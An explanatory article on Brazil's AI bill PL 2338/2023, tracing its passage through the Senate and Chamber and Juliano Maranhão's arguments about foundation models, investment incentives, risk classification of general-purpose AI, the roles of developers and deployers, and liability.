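# Juliano Maranhão on rules for general-purpose and generative AI in Brazil's AI bill

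## What is Brazil's AI bill, and what part has Juliano Maranhão played in it?

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) is Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence. It would create a national legal framework for developing and using AI systems. The Federal Senate approved it in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has had it since March 2025 but has not voted on it, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet law. The text began as a draft by the Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts that the Senate set up in 2022. Juliano Souza de Albuquerque Maranhão, a professor at the University of São Paulo's law school, was a member of the commission.

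Maranhão volunteered two other roles when he testified to senators on 17 October 2023, according to *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the verbatim record of the hearing from the Senado Federal (Federal Senate). He is a director of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, a scholarly society, and of the Legal Grounds Institute, which runs a Brazilian forum on responsible AI. He said the forum's members come from all sectors of Brazilian industry and from the public sector, and use AI intensively. He gave both roles as reasons for speaking that day about the effect of foundation models on the bill, a subject he said the forum's members had raised as a concern. Many of those members are presumably organisations that the bill would regulate, which is relevant to his later comments on investment.

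His part in the drafting is harder to measure. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge, chaired the Commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member in charge of the report. None of the five former members who spoke at the October hearing credited a particular article to anyone. Maranhão said the group had discussed rules to promote investment in AI but left them out of the draft, and he wanted to reopen that question.

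### From the first bill to the Senate's vote

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020, a bill of foundations, principles and guidelines for AI, and the Chamber passed it after hearings and amendments. It reached the Senate on 3 February 2022, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020). Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, responded by creating the Commission of Jurists. The Commission held public hearings and an international seminar, and it worked from Bismarck's text, as its member Fabricio da Mota Alves told the October hearing. Its own draft was much more detailed. Pacheco introduced that draft as PL 2338 in May 2023, according to the OECD policy database entry *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026).

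Maranhão told the senators that supporters of the older bill thought the new one so detailed that its governance rules could stifle investment, while supporters of the new one thought the older bill too generic to give investors legal certainty. Mota Alves disliked this framing and preferred to see the new bill as a more mature version of the older one. Bruno Bioni, another former member and the founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, argued for detail. He said a principle of non-discrimination achieves nothing unless the law also gives people a right to an explanation and makes organisations assess the impact of their algorithms. Maranhão agreed that the two bills need not compete, but complained that neither had rules to remove obstacles to investment in innovation.

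The Senate created the Commission before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code) a subject of everyday conversation. Pacheco introduced the bill about six months after the release. What former members of the Commission said in October 2023 fits this timeline. Mendes described generative AI's risks as ones "we are now beginning to perceive". Maranhão said that every country was discussing how to adapt its legislation to the new foundation models. He, at least, saw these models as a development the draft now had to catch up with.

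By then the bill was before a temporary Senate committee on AI, known as the CTIA, which had up to 120 days to examine the Commission's work and any related bills. Senado Federal's notes on its membership show that on 17 August 2023 the committee elected Senator Carlos Viana as chair and Senator Marcos Pontes as vice-chair, and that Viana named Senator Eduardo Gomes rapporteur. At the October hearing, Gomes complained about the quality of the objections he was receiving. He said one critic had spent five minutes telling him what was wrong with the report but could not name a solution. He asked the jurists to pass on specific points. Maranhão spoke next and said he would follow that suggestion by keeping to a single topic. He testified in the Senate again in July 2024.

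The 120 days became almost sixteen months. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the bill's procedural record, lists the steps. Gomes read out a revised report on 4 July 2024. Five days later, the committee postponed considering it, the same day Senator Marcos Rogério asked to delay both the debate and the vote. In September, the committee held another hearing, on self-regulation and good practice. The speakers included a lawyer for the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and a vice-president of a technology trade association in Washington.

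Gomes presented a further version on 28 November. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* describes it as a retreat from stricter duties for high-risk activities and a move towards private interests. According to the paper, Gomes removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the CNI's request. Data Privacy Brasil had publicly opposed weakening the bill, and its founder had helped write the original draft, but its account of what Gomes removed is specific enough to check against the texts.

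The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024. It did so by a symbolic vote, without a roll call, after the party blocs had struck a deal and senators had filed almost 200 amendments, according to the Brasil de Fato news report *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The full Senate approved it on 10 December. The official record lists four senators against (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta), though some later accounts call that vote unanimous. With the vote, the Senate shelved PL 21/2020 and six other AI bills. It sent the approved text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

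The bill's official description had changed by the time it reached the Chamber. Pacheco's version dealt simply with "the use of Artificial Intelligence". Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), which set up a committee for the bill, lists the development, promotion and "ethical and responsible use" of AI. Maranhão had used the same word for promotion, *fomento*, in 2023 to describe what both bills lacked. A single shared word is weak evidence that he influenced the change, and others may well have wanted it included.

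### How the bill sorts AI by risk

The 2023 text of the bill sets stricter rules for more dangerous AI systems. At the October hearing, Mendes explained this approach by comparing a spam filter, which can do little harm, with a facial recognition system, which can lead to someone being jailed. She cited a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people jailed in Brazil through facial monitoring were Black. A law that treated both systems alike would either burden spam filters for no reason or leave facial recognition almost unsupervised.

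Bioni said the highest risks, such as manipulating people's thinking or addicting children and adolescents, are not negotiable. Next come high-risk systems, whose uses Article 17 of the 2023 text lists. Bioni's example was software that screens job applicants' CVs. Whoever is responsible for a high-risk system must document it, test its robustness and accuracy, manage its data and take steps to make its results explainable. Other systems face lighter rules. The bill first requires a preliminary assessment to determine a system's risk level. The Article 17 list can change, since the bill allows for reclassification with the participation of business, civil society and academia.

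Mendes presented the bill as a combination of a risk-based model and a rights-based one. It gives people rights they can claim directly: to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to have a decision explained, to contest it if it has significant legal effects, and to have a human being take part. Thiago Sombra, also a former member of the Commission, stressed what he called co-regulation, in which a company itself judges the impact of the system it means to put on the market. How much protection that gives presumably depends on who checks the company's judgement. For supervision, the jurists proposed a central authority that would coordinate the existing sector regulators.

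All of this assumes that somebody can identify the system and its purpose. For newer AI, it helps to distinguish between a model, a system and a use. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, or further training for a narrower task. Maranhão's example was a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, fine-tuned to work with legal documents. A system is the finished product built on the model, such as a research tool with a search box and a database of judgments. A use is what an organisation does with that product. A law firm might use it to look up precedents, while a public body might use the same tool to help decide who qualifies for free legal aid. The possible harm differs between these uses even though the model is the same.

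Bioni made the same point about the bill itself, in which risk depends mainly on how a technology is used. He noted that a technology that filters CVs and one that answers questions on a company's website may have had the same technical training, but the first calls for more care because it can deny somebody a job.

"General-purpose AI" and "generative AI" are easy to confuse with "foundation model". General-purpose AI can serve many different uses, including ones its developer did not plan. Generative AI is defined by what it produces, such as text or images. ChatGPT is both, and it runs on a foundation model. A tool that only writes product descriptions is generative but not general-purpose.

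The bill also distinguishes the developer, who builds an AI system or has it built, from the deployer, who puts it to use. The 2023 text uses *fornecedor* (supplier) and *operador* (operator) for these roles, and later versions use *aplicador* for the deployer. When a system is made for one purpose, such as filtering CVs, both can see what the risk is. But a company that trains a foundation model may know very little about what its customers' customers will do with it, and the later versions of the bill had to address this difficulty.

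The 2023 text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), did touch on the matter, since its principles included preventing and mitigating "systemic risks" arising from intended or unintended uses and from unforeseen effects. In the debate over large models, systemic risk has come to mean large-scale harm from a widely used or very capable model, whatever its application. But this was only a principle, and by Bioni's argument a principle needs procedures before it can bind anyone.

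### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ordered a special committee for the bill on 4 April 2025, with 34 full members and 34 substitutes, according to Congresso em Foco's *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA* (2025). He named Aguinaldo Ribeiro rapporteur, the post Ribeiro had held for Brazil's tax reform, and Luísa Canziani became chair. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025) scheduled hearings for June to September 2025, followed by a report and a committee vote. The consultations ran past September, and the committee held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, which two of the Chamber's legislative consultants summarised (Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*).

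The Senate's text also had a constitutional problem. It set up a governance system for AI, but a senator had proposed it, and only the executive branch may propose laws that create administrative structures. The government therefore sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 to create that system. The law firm Barbieri Advogados explains in *Brazil's AI Act* that the Chamber must merge the two bills before or during its vote.

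Motta and Ribeiro then agreed to a final report on 19 May 2026 and a vote of the full Chamber on 27 May. Both dates passed without result, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). On 9 June Motta postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported him saying that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate first. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) also reported him saying that Ribeiro's report was unfinished.

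His concern about the Senate has a practical basis, because the senators must vote again if the Chamber changes the bill significantly, as Barbieri Advogados points out. A text agreed beforehand would make the outcome of that second vote much less uncertain.

By July, the press was reporting that no vote was expected until after the October elections. On 21 August, the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's report and had no date for a vote, according to TozziniFreire. Four days later, a news site in his home state of Paraíba described him as the bill's rapporteur and as keeping the subject on his agenda during the election campaign (PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026)).

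The elections have passed without visible progress on the bill. On 5 November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still discussed the bill's stage in the Chamber and what it would require of AI developers, including payment to copyright holders. The Chamber did pass a technology bill at the beginning of December, but it concerns competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). There is no sign yet of a published report from Ribeiro on PL 2338 or of a new date for the vote. The Senate's text of December 2024 remains the only version that either house has approved, and the Chamber can rewrite any part of it, including the risk categories.

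## What does Maranhão think foundation models change, and what should the law do about it?

Maranhão thinks foundation models mainly change who can compete in AI. He argues that developers used to build specialised systems independently but now work along a supply chain that depends on very expensive models, and that Brazil has to decide whether to build such models or only apply other countries'. He made this case to the Senate AI committee on 17 October 2023 and again on 2 July 2024. In October 2023 he also mentioned the roles of suppliers, operators and users, and the authorship of AI-generated works, but considered neither question crucial.

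### From separate systems to a supply chain

In the older market, a company might, for example, collect legal documents, train a model to sort them and sell the result. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Maranhão told the October hearing that a three-stage ecosystem was replacing this market. In the first stage, companies supply computing power, teams of experts and training data. In the second, developers build foundation models or fine-tune existing ones. In the third, organisations apply the models in-house or in products for customers.

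By July 2024 he had put energy at the start of the chain, making four stages: energy; data, expertise and computing capacity; large models; and applications. He testified from abroad on a bad connection. The verbatim record of that hearing, Senado Federal's *18ª* (2024), marks nine breaks in his audio, several in mid-sentence, so parts of the July argument are lost.

Maranhão put the cost of a large foundation model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and in July he added that developers also need good-quality data. High fixed costs keep newcomers out of many industries. A developer has to spend most of the money before it has anything to sell, and a newcomer with few customers can't spread the cost over millions of users as a large developer can. Starting a business that builds applications on these models is still cheap, but the business rents the model from a supplier that can raise the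 price or withdraw it. Maranhão probably exaggerated the contrast when he said the older market had no barriers to entry, since specialised systems also needed data and experts.

Two other witnesses in July described Brazil's position similarly. Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, said that today's AI systems use many technologies that foreign companies produce and run, and that firms were already selling services built on ChatGPT. He could not tell how the bill would deal with this. Jean Paul Neumann, who spoke for Assespro, a federation of Brazilian IT trade associations, said that none of the world's leading models was Brazilian. He guessed that more than 90% of the models in use in Brazil came from third parties, mostly open-source imports.

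Maranhão wanted Brazil to go beyond the application stage. His main example was Portuguese language models, where he thought Brazil could lead the world, and perhaps serve Spanish and other Latin languages as well. In July he added that the country was advanced in AI for image analysis and medicine. The surviving parts of his testimony to the senators include no figures or named projects to support either claim.

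### The remedies he proposed

Most of his proposals would move money, data or customers towards Brazilian developers. His first example in October was public procurement. He said public bodies had been developing AI in-house because contract rules were too rigid for them to order a solution to a specific problem. He wanted the law to give preference to more flexible contracts, which would also bring private developers closer to the public sector. In July he called the tender rules anachronistic and said the state rarely bought AI systems.

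He also wanted to use two existing public funds for AI. The National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development would pay for large projects in computing capacity, databases and specialist training. The Fund for the Defence of Diffuse Rights, which serves shared interests such as consumer protection, would pay for what he called "AI for good". In July he gave the example of a system that helps consumers who know less than the companies they deal with.

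Maranhão wanted public-private partnerships to build large datasets and foundation models. He pointed out that Brazil already has a digital public administration, with data from the courts and the public health system, SUS, that could be used to train models. He also wanted to remove legal limits on companies' investment in universities. He credited this kind of cooperation with much of Germany's success in "Industry 4.0", the automation of manufacturing with connected digital systems.

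Maranhão welcomed the bill's sustainability rules. For both environmental and commercial reasons, he wanted Brazil to argue in international forums that AI should run on clean energy. If other countries adopted that rule, Brazil could become a major supplier.

These proposals don't depend on one another. Brazil could earn money from clean energy without training any models, and procurement reform would probably be most helpful to companies that build applications. The funds, partnerships and datasets matter more directly to whether Brazil can develop its own foundation models.

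### Eleven measures, then three

In July, Maranhão said he had "insisted a lot" in the Commission of Jurists on a chapter about investment, but that the original bill contained no rules on the subject. This was a little too strong, since in October he had already pointed to the bill's Article 38 on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), which contains Gomes's report for a June 2024 committee meeting, also lists measures to promote innovation among the original bill's contents.

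Maranhão said that after criticism from several sectors, the committee's preliminary text included eleven measures to stimulate innovation, in Article 50. The next version had three, in what was now Article 54. By his account, these consisted of sandboxes and help for small and medium-sized companies. He thought such help was very important, but said Brazil could not enter the global market through incentives for startups and small companies alone. Sandboxes would also cost the public administration money to run.

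The text that Gomes presented in June has three guidelines, as Maranhão says, but doesn't fully match his description. The first guideline covers two of the things he wanted, state purchases of innovative solutions and public-private partnerships. The second is investment in research, with Brazil's technological autonomy and its competitiveness abroad among the aims. Only the third, on financing equipment and technology that are hard to obtain, is specifically for small and medium-sized companies and research centres. Sandboxes have separate articles. The guidelines are in Article 56, not 54, which may be due to bad numbering, since the draft uses several article numbers twice and jumps from 53 to 55.

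His objection to their legal force is harder to answer. He said that even the eleven earlier measures had been guidelines, and he wanted rules that would apply directly, or at least a deadline for the executive to issue implementing regulations. A guideline favouring state purchases does not change the tender rules he blamed for the lack of them. He also called it a setback that the new text no longer directed the Diffuse Rights Fund towards AI. The text did keep the science fund, in an article giving priority to AI research and projects.

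### What the Senate approved in December 2024

The approved text has five guidelines instead of three. It keeps the June ones and adds sustainable data centres and multidisciplinary research centres.

| Maranhão's proposal | Text of June 2024 | Text approved in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible public procurement | Guideline on state purchases of innovative solutions | Same guideline; no new tender rules |
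| Science and technology fund | Priority for AI research and projects | Same |
| Diffuse Rights Fund | No measure | No measure |
| Public-private partnerships | Guideline | Guideline, plus simplified regulation for some projects |
| University-industry cooperation | Research funding, but no rules on company investment in universities | Guideline on research centres, plus simplified regulation for some partnerships |
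| Public datasets | Guideline on publishing data in open, structured form | Same |
| Clean energy | Priority for energy-efficient systems | Same, plus guideline on sustainable data centres |

The text approved in December is weaker than the June version in one respect. Article 59 now says only that public administration "may" promote innovation in AI, whereas the June version said that it "will promote" it.

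Article 73 comes closer to what Maranhão asked for. It requires the regulators to create simplified regimes with more flexible obligations for innovation and research, projects in the public interest, and certain partnerships. The executive must also provide economic incentives in these cases, though the article sets no deadline or amount. Open standards and formats can qualify too, but not if they are high-risk or fall under the bill's section on general-purpose and generative AI. A Brazilian developer that released a foundation model openly would therefore need another ground for lighter treatment, such as the public interest.

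The overlap between Maranhão's proposals and these additions doesn't establish that he influenced the final text, because many other people were involved. Gomes had told the July hearing, before Maranhão spoke, that it was time to cut bureaucracy and create capacity for investment. According to the Senado Federal, Senator Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, proposed a late amendment to put free zones for data centres among the innovation guidelines. The approved guidelines include data centres but not free zones. Brasil de Fato reported that senators and ministries negotiated over the new version after lobbying by technology companies and the CNI had helped to stop a vote on Gomes's report.

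### Could Brazil build its own foundation models?

Maranhão used Neumann's presentation, earlier in the July hearing, as evidence that large models require heavy investment. Neumann had said that the first Transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cost US$930 to train, while Google's Gemini Ultra, from the end of 2023, cost almost US$200 million. He said Elon Musk's company xAI was then spending US$1.8 billion to train a model, and that the science ministry's entire budget for innovation projects that year was at most R$13 billion. At the exchange rate implied by his figures, about R$5.50 to the dollar, the xAI model would have used up roughly three quarters of that budget and Gemini Ultra about a twelfth.

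These figures are dated and describe some of the most expensive models of their time. They suggest that Brazil could not realistically have competed at the frontier with the ministry's money alone, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a smaller model for Portuguese. A developer can also fine-tune an open-source model, which costs far less than training a large model from scratch. In October, Maranhão placed fine-tuning in the same stage as building foundation models, so by his definition Brazil can enter the middle of the chain fairly cheaply.

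But this brings back some of the dependence he wanted to avoid. A Brazilian company that fine-tunes an open foreign model can keep using its own copy, but it relies on the original developer for the next generation. Whether that's acceptable depends on what Brazil wants a national model for. The model's origin may not matter to a court that needs a reliable tool for Portuguese documents, but it would matter a great deal to a government worried about losing access to foreign technology.

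Portuguese alone is probably not much of an advantage, since the large foreign models already handle it well. Brazil's court and health records would be harder for a foreign company to match, so public datasets are perhaps the most promising item on Maranhão's list. They also raise the most obvious legal difficulty, because health records contain personal data and Gomes's June text kept Brazil's data protection law in force for text and data mining of such data. A partnership to build a health dataset would need to settle who may use the records, and on what terms, before anyone trained a model on them.

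The idea of national models had other supporters in 2025. The AI researcher Dora Kaufman wrote in her slides for a September hearing in the Câmara dos Deputados that developing and adopting national models, systems and solutions was strategic for Brazil's future. An August presentation to the Câmara proposed distributing data centres and submarine cables more widely, and basing public support on formal partnerships between research institutions and companies. It also proposed limiting sandboxes to recognised innovation ecosystems, to prevent uncoordinated sandboxes from multiplying.

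Public investment doesn't have to wait for the bill, because the government already has a Brazilian AI Plan. The Senate's science committee held a hearing on the plan's main initiatives in October 2025 as part of an evaluation of AI policy, according to Senado Federal's *27ª* (2025). The bill doesn't set an amount for public investment. It gives AI priority in the science fund, which affects how the government divides the fund's money but doesn't make the fund larger.

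Rules to protect competition are another response to high barriers to entry. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, asked for such rules, warning that big technology companies were investing heavily in buying or controlling newcomers. It pointed to the British competition authority's work to keep markets for foundation models fair and open. Maranhão's diagnosis would support such rules, but he proposes none in his surviving testimony. He wanted Brazil to produce its own competitors, which is slower and costs public money but could give the country skills and infrastructure that competition rules alone would not.

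### Does regulation discourage investment?

In October 2023, Maranhão presented investment rules as an addition to the bill, but at a Senate seminar the following year he was more critical of its basic design. Maranhão (2024), in *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, described PL 2338 as a "traditional model", in which the state imposes risk-management rules on suppliers and operators in every sector, under threat of sanctions, to protect the rights of affected people. In his slides, he proposed an "alternative or preparatory regulation" for the Brazilian market that combined measures for innovation, voluntary private certification validated by the state, and a seal for responsible AI. It is unclear from this phrase whether he wanted certification to replace the bill's duties or to come before them.

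Bruno Bioni had defended the opposite view at the October hearing. He said regulation is not against innovation, because clear rights and duties create trust. He compared innovation to a marathon rather than a 100-metre sprint, and said that without minimum guarantees people lose confidence in economic exchanges and in the technology itself. This is a reasonable case for regulating AI, but it doesn't really answer Maranhão's question of who would pay to build it. Bioni was mostly talking about people's willingness to use AI, and even if everyone in Brazil trusted the AI systems they used, those systems could all be foreign.

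Rodrigo Badaró, who spoke for the Brazilian Bar Association in July 2024, said billions of dollars were going into AI abroad and nothing into AI in Brazil, so regulation might help by creating a favourable environment. He also asked how the government could justify public funding for an unregulated sector. "Nothing" was surely an exaggeration, but Brazil had no general AI law at the time, so the bill's duties could not have caused the shortage of investment he described, though that does not show that passing the bill would end it.

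Compliance costs are also in dispute. Neumann feared that governance could cost more than the AI project itself and that only large companies could afford it. Paula Guedes, of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, cited the European Commission's estimate, from the impact study for its own AI law, that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. She said the extra cost for those systems would be close to zero in sectors that already had similar obligations and 5% to 10% elsewhere. She also pointed out that the Brazilian bill has a section on small companies and startups.

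An opinion piece in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) contrasted that estimate with a survey in which 33% of European startups expected their products to count as high-risk. Both figures could be right, since founders may overestimate their obligations. But a founder who expects heavy duties may put off investing even if that expectation turns out to be wrong, so early guidance from a regulator could matter as much as the duties themselves.

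The same piece called the bill's fines of up to R$50 million a death sentence for a startup, because a typical early investment round in Brazilian AI raised R$10 million to R$50 million in 2024. But it overlooks that the same clause also appears to limit fines for private companies to 2% of gross revenue in Brazil. A startup with revenue of R$10 million would then face at most R$200,000 per infraction, and the authority would have to consider its finances. Suspension of its only product, which the bill also allows, would be a much more serious threat.

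Later arguments for regulation have come largely from the same people. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), which Bioni founded, concluded after the Chamber's 2025 hearings that regulation and innovation complement each other. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman and other technology leaders had asked the US Congress for extensive regulation only two years earlier, and attributed the industry's change of tone partly to its new closeness to the Trump government. That is a good reason to be wary of companies' general complaints about regulation, but it is little evidence of what this bill would cost a Brazilian developer.

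The approved text includes some of what Maranhão proposed at the seminar. Companies may set up self-regulatory bodies, the coordinating authority issues guidance on certification, and joining a voluntary code of good practice can count in a company's favour when regulators decide on a penalty. But these measures supplement the bill's compulsory duties, which a certified company would still have to meet.

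## Who carries the duties, and how is a model without a fixed use classified by risk?

In October 2023, Maranhão mentioned two legal questions that he did not consider crucial: the roles of suppliers, operators and users, and the authorship of AI-generated works. He gave a view only on authorship. According to Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he thought Congress should wait for the courts rather than regulate it in advance, because it is extremely complex under copyright law. Waiting would leave anyone who publishes AI-generated work unsure of their rights until somebody brought a suitable case, but Congress would avoid fixing a rule for tools that the public had been using for less than a year. His remark covered only what AI produces. The bill does address a separate dispute, whether developers may train models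 on protected works. Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders said the June 2024 version would let copyright holders refuse such use or negotiate payment for it, according to Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

Maranhão gave no reason for considering the roles less important. They are hard to dismiss because he described a supply chain with three stages, while the bill he had helped to draft recognised only two roles.

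### Two roles, then three

The 2023 text has two roles, supplier and operator. These suit a bank that buys a credit-scoring program, but they are a poor fit for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's language model and sells the result, because that company is both a customer and a supplier.

Gomes (2024), in *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, added an intermediary who makes a system available for others to operate. He called this intermediary the *fornecedor*, a word that had meant the developer in 2023. The December 2024 text uses "distributor" instead.

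Article 18 of the text now before Brazil's National Congress treats a deployer or distributor as a developer if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. Article 4 doesn't define "substantial modification", so regulators would have to decide how much fine-tuning counts. Someone who commissions a system and uses it in a service under their own name can also be a developer. The flexible contracts that Maranhão wanted for public bodies would therefore probably make some of those bodies developers.

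### Classifying a model with many uses

The bill's risk levels depend on use, but a foundation model has no particular use before anyone builds on it and may have thousands afterwards. The bill's three versions deal with this differently.

| | 2023 text | June 2024 text | December 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for the supplier | Compulsory for developer and deployer | Optional, but compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative AI |
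| Uses that a general-purpose developer must consider | Those the supplier indicates | Those it can reasonably expect | Those it can reasonably expect |
| Testing of general-purpose AI | No separate rule | Developer must show through tests that it has identified and reduced foreseeable risks | Article 30: developer must document tests if there is systemic risk |
| Systemic risk | A general principle | No definition | Defined, and brings extra duties |

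Under the 2023 wording, a supplier that indicated only harmless purposes could presumably give its model a low risk rating, whatever its customers later did with it. The June wording closed that gap, but under it almost every general-purpose model has at least one high-risk purpose. For example, anyone who sells a general chatbot can expect some customers to use it to compare job applicants, which is a high-risk use. A regulator would therefore learn very little from the assessment.

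The December text handles this a little better. Under Article 29, the developer identifies the model's expected risk "levels", in the plural, so one assessment could give a low level for summarising articles and a high one for screening CVs. The article does not specify what the developer must do about the high-risk uses. Article 18 partly fills this gap by matching each company's duties to the stage of the system's life that the company controls and to its knowledge of the system's design and use.

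The developer checks the expected uses against the bill's list of high-risk ones, so changes to that list also affect how these models are classified. Gomes had included the large-scale automated recommendation of content to keep people engaged, but the December list leaves it out. Whatever the classification, developers must take measures to prevent the use of their systems for the purposes that Article 13 prohibits, such as producing child sexual abuse material.

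### Should the preliminary assessment be compulsory?

The June text required everyone to make the assessment and keep it on file for five years. In the December text, it is mostly a good practice that earns a company some benefits, such as possible priority in later conformity checks, but it remains mandatory for general-purpose and generative AI. Oddly, this means a company that sells a CV filter can skip the assessment, although its product is plainly high-risk, while the developer of a chatbot must do one.

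The CV company would still owe the duties for high-risk systems, including a full algorithmic impact assessment, which examines effects on fundamental rights. But a company that never assesses its product may not notice that those duties apply, or may find it convenient to ignore them. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* reported that Gomes had changed rules that raised costs for industry and had focused the governance measures on high-risk technologies. Letting companies choose whether to assess their products is consistent with those changes.

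Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede had defended the compulsory version of the assessment at the July hearing, in answer to a claim from the day before that it amounted to prior censorship. She said the assessment only establishes how risky a system is and does not in itself stop anyone from developing or using it. She was right about the June text, under which companies assessed themselves and Article 12 did not make them wait for approval. She was less convincing when she added that people who fear governance duties so much must know they are developing AI irresponsibly, because a careful company can also worry about cost or about not knowing which rules will apply to it.

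Patricia Peck, a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, raised a better objection at the 1 July hearing, recorded in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). She pointed out that a regulator could reclassify a system after a company had invested in it for years. The company might then need expensive new controls or even find its product prohibited. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, thought such changes inevitable, because a system that is high-risk today may be low-risk tomorrow, and vice versa. He wanted a council to update the risk tables regularly and the law to contain only principles.

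The December text partly addresses Peck's concern. The authority can still reclassify a system, but only after notifying the company and letting it defend itself. Regulators must provide a transitional period when they add a new kind of high-risk use, but the paragraph on reclassifying an individual system doesn't require one.

### Systemic risk

The December text also covers a model's overall effects. Article 4 defines systemic risk as the potential negative effects of a "general-purpose and generative" system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The definition sets no threshold for computing power, capability or number of users. The developer is the first to judge whether there is systemic risk, in its own preliminary assessment, and has an incentive to find none because finding it brings more work.

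A developer that does find it must meet the requirements of Article 30 before putting the system on the market. It has to:

- describe the model, and document its tests and the risks it could not remove;
- use only data that it collected and processed lawfully, and publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources;
- write documentation and instructions that other companies in the chain can understand.

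These requirements also cover models released under free and open-source licences. Their testing requirement is weaker than the June rule that Romeu quoted to the senators. That rule made developers demonstrate "the identification, reduction and mitigation" of reasonably foreseeable risks, which is harder than documenting tests. Regulators may simplify or waive the duties in this part of the bill, depending on the risk and the state of the technology.

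The phrase "general-purpose and generative" is unclear. It could mean systems that are both, or systems that are either. If it means either, the rules on systemic risk would extend to a tool that only writes product descriptions, which would be odd. But if it means both, the developer of a specialised image generator used for fraud would escape the compulsory assessment. Gomes had raised concerns about this kind of realistic synthetic content in his June report.

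### One legal tool, two users

Maranhão gives the example of a language model fine-tuned for legal documents. Suppose a foreign company supplies the model through an API, which lets other companies' software use it. A Brazilian company fine-tunes the model and sells a research and drafting tool under its own name to a law firm and a court. Under the text before Brazil's National Congress, the main duties would probably be divided as follows.

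| | Law firm drafts a contract | Judge uses the tool to help decide a case |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model company | Preliminary assessment; cooperation with the tool company; Article 30 duties if there is systemic risk | Same |
| Brazilian tool company | Security and respect for affected people's rights | Also tests, operating records, measures against bias, information for the court and an impact assessment |
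| User of the tool | Security and respect for affected people's rights | Also records of results, tests and human supervision, and measures against bias |

The firm's use is not high-risk, because the entry on justice in Article 14 covers only systems that help judicial authorities investigate facts and apply the law. If the firm began using the same tool to rank job applicants, that use would be high-risk under the entry on recruitment. The firm would also count as a developer, because it would have changed the tool's purpose.

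Whether the court's use falls in the category depends on the task. The entry applies only where there is a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law, and it excludes administrative work. Another provision excludes technology that does not influence a decision or that performs a narrow procedural task. Advising a judge on whether to keep a defendant in jail would fall in the category, while sorting new cases by subject would not. Searching for precedents is harder to place, because the tool doesn't decide anything but does determine which past judgments the judge sees first.

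If the use is high-risk, the people in the case can ask for an explanation, challenge the result and have a human review it. The court's own duties are less clear. Article 23 adds rules for public bodies that use high-risk AI, including a duty to record who used a system, in which case and why. But it covers the judiciary only "when performing administrative functions", and the high-risk entry on justice excludes those functions. So a judge who used the tool to help decide a case would apparently not have to keep that record under Article 23, although it would be particularly useful there.

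The bill also leaves unclear who would supervise the court. It defines sector authorities as bodies of the federal executive, which can hardly inspect how judges reach their decisions. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, already had a resolution on AI. Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian Bar Association told the July hearing that a working group was updating it.

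If the tool invents a precedent and someone suffers a loss, the bill leaves compensation largely to existing law. The 2023 text had a separate chapter on the liability of suppliers and operators. Gomes replaced its rules with those of the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code, which he thought had already proved adequate. Marcos Ferrari, who spoke in July for the telecoms employers' association Conexis Brasil Digital, wanted the law to set separate degrees of liability for developers and operators. The December text sets no fixed shares, but requires judges to consider the system's autonomy, its risk and the kind of companies involved. They must also reverse the burden of proof if the way the system works makes it excessively hard for the victim to prove the case.

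### Daily updates and imported models

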